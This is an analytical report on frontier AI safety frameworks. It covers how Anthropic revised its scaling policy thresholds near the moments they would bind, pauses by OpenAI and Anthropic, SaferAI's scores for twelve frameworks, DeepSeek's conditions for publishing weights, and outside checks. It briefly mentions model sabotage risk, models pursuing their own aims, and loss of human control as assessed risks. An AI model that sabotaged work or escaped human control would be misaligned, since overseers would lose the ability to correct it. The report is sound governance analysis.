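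Karnofsky is right about the text of the policy, which contained the exception. But a pledge that staff describe as binding affects where people choose to work and what outsiders think the company will do. Anthropic can also still change its rules quickly. Version 3.4 requires the board to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's oversight body, but Anthropic only has to publish a revision by the day it takes effect. It could therefore replace a threshold just before a model reached it. A notice period of, say, six months would make that much harder.

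Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a model that has crossed its automated-research threshold, but only for as long as the lead lasts. If Anthropic were three months ahead and stopped completely while its rivals continued at the same pace, the lead would be gone in three months. RAND allows 6 to 12 months for SL3 alone. The delay could therefore leave time for monitoring and software repairs, but not for most of the slower work.

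### Rules that changed as they began to matter

Several smaller changes came close to the moment at which the old rule would have mattered.

| Change | What happened around the same time |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024: Anthropic extends the interval between tests from three months to six | It had completed its latest tests three days late |
| 14 May 2025: Anthropic excludes more insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security must stop | It releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 later that month |
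| August 2025: xAI publishes its final framework without the specific thresholds in its draft | Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds |
| 24 February 2026: Anthropic replaces its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work with a later one | Two weeks earlier, it had said the old threshold was becoming hard to rule out |

Anthropic (2026) says on its policy updates page that the longer interval was meant to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. That is a fair reason, but the longer interval also lets models improve further before the next test. The same review found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. In one area, the tests were also not designed to confirm the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic said it could not predict such a margin with confidence, and relied on past observations and rough estimates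 instead. It judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

The May 2025 change was a revised footnote. Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic's reasoning may well be sound for the biological threat it had in mind, but the company made its security standard easier to meet days before it first had to announce that a model met it. The change also makes ASL-3 harder to compare with RAND's SL3, which is meant to cover insiders.

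The February 2026 change had a more direct effect on timing. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" once a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. This was an argument that Anthropic had identified and reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own aims. On 10 February Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Version 3.0 of the policy then dropped the threshold and the duty to make the case. Anthropic still recommends a similar argument for the whole industry, but at the later threshold.

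Companies often discover that a rule is badly written only when they have to apply it, so honest corrections would also cluster around these moments. Some of Anthropic's revisions also tightened its rules. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews. The dates alone don't prove bad faith, but they do mean that outsiders shouldn't count on a published threshold still being there when a model reaches it.

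### Delays that developers accepted

Developers have also given up time and money. OpenAI paused training several times in 2026, and Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Holding Mythos back was probably a larger sacrifice than the six-week delay, because the model was already finished and rivals could use those months to catch up with it.

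Tech Trenches doubts that the later delay cost much. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. On the morning the delay made headlines, the shares rose about 7%. But an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic had, however, warned investors in its listing prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue.

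These delays suggest that developers will sometimes accept a setback, but they are weaker evidence that developers keep to their triggers. Anthropic announced its six-week delay after dropping its pledge to pause, and no threshold required the delay. OpenAI's first pause followed a break-in that its tests had not predicted.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the closest thing to a test of a top-level trigger. Its 2025 framework required a halt at Critical until OpenAI had specified the necessary protections, but in August the company paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new controls. Under the framework's wording, a supporter could call this compliance, since OpenAI was specifying the protections as it went. A critic could equally answer that the framework called for a halt, and that OpenAI had apparently still not published the revised version.

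### How much the frameworks commit developers to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure how much these frameworks specify. Working at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, they scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its decisions. One or two researchers gave the first scores, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment, and two others checked them. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

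| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis, including thresholds | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
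| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |

The median score was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best treatment of each criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new research.

Few companies set measurable thresholds. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for putting numbers on the danger level, and most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". None scored above 10% for putting numbers on how well its safeguards against misuse must work, for example by requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed. Google DeepMind did better than most on security because it ties its thresholds to RAND's security levels. OpenAI scored only 10% for describing how much security is enough, although it lists many of the controls it would use.

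In the same study, seven companies scored 10% or less for saying how often they would test their models. Anthropic scored 100% because it set limits in both elapsed time and computing, and Naver scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. No company scored above 50% on halting development when protections fall short. xAI, for instance, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances.

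The scores reflect what companies wrote, so a company with good habits and a thin document scores badly. They also don't show whether a company keeps its promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share its test results. A threshold can also score well and still be set too high. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Other assessors rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, for example, looks at more than the frameworks, and so gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

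Anthropic earned its top score for version 2.2, which it replaced in February 2026, so its 50% for a commitment to halt was for a commitment that no longer exists. Stelling and colleagues found that other commitments had also weakened over time, often without a clear explanation, and they want companies to publish change logs that give reasons. Anthropic does this, so outsiders can reconstruct much of its record, whereas companies that revise their rules quietly may look more consistent than they are.

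### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

The Chinese developer DeepSeek normally publishes its model weights for anyone to download, so its trigger is of a different kind. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized the documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model for not mentioning any safety testing before release. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that allows it to keep its most capable models closed.

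DeepSeek will rate each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Inc. Russia describes the three levels:

| Level | Ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open models | Standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open models, but below the leading closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee, possibly with a staged release |
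| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

The safety margin applies only to publishing the weights of an L3 model. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes the policy as saying that DeepSeek may stop such a release unless its analysis of "red lines" ends with an internally documented margin. If DeepSeek can't show one, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities. It decides separately whether to offer the model through its website or to other companies' software. It also plans to test models it is considering for download with its online protections switched off, which is sensible because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those protections.

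DeepSeek can act on this trigger without lead time, because it doesn't have to build anything to withhold a model's weights. It could still lose customers who want to run models on their own machines, since they could turn to Alibaba or Moonshot AI. It would also have to protect the withheld weights from theft, which a company that publishes its weights doesn't have to do.

The weakness is that the levels depend on what other companies have released. A model rated L3 today could become L2 when an American company releases a better closed model, without becoming any less dangerous. DeepSeek could argue that attackers would by then have access to something better, but the closed model comes with refusals and monitoring, which a downloaded model need not have. If Chinese developers are really 6 to 7 months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, DeepSeek may rarely have an L3 model.

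Outsiders also won't see the margin, and DeepSeek says its red lines are based mainly on expert judgement. Even so, the policy is a considerable step in an industry that has published very little. The same Bulgarian report cites an October analysis by SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

### What outsiders can check

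A law can require a developer to publish a framework without ensuring that the framework is strict. California's SB 53 goes somewhat further. Stelling and colleagues note that it provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under an hour, so the fine matters less than the accompanying publicity and legal trouble. The rule also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, since they can't be fined for missing a date they never set.

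The arrangements below differ in whether an outsider can tell that a developer is acting too late.

| Check | What it covers | What it reveals about timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to publish a framework | Whether the document exists | Nothing |
| SB 53's fines | Whether the developer follows its own document | Whether it kept any deadlines it set itself |
| EU Code of Practice | The whole framework, which goes to the EU's AI Office | When the developer expects crossings, and whether it reviews its framework on schedule |
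| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Whether the company followed its main procedures | Whether required reports were on time |
| Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | The company's evidence and reasoning, with few redactions | Whether it judged a crossing correctly, usually after it has decided to proceed |
| Evaluators inside the company | Unreleased models, internal data and interviews with staff | Whether a crossing or a promised delay is happening now |

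The EU's check is the only legal one here that looks ahead. The AI Office could work out whether a company had started on a slow safeguard early enough by comparing the safeguard's lead time with the forecast date for crossing a capability threshold. It would have to ask companies for the lead times.

Anthropic's policy places outside review late in the process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether to proceed. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It says it wants the review to finish before the board sees the report, but doesn't yet require this. If Anthropic justifies proceeding largely by the risks that rivals already create, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.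 This adds an internal check on the argument Anthropic used when it dropped its pledge, but not an external one.

Evaluators inside a company are best placed to notice a late response because they don't have to wait for a published report. METR's November study of Anthropic's research is the clearest example. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold for automated research.

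But only Anthropic can make that finding under its policy, and doing so would burden the company. Outside review would become compulsory for any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers the model, and Anthropic could also have to delay development if it had a clear lead.
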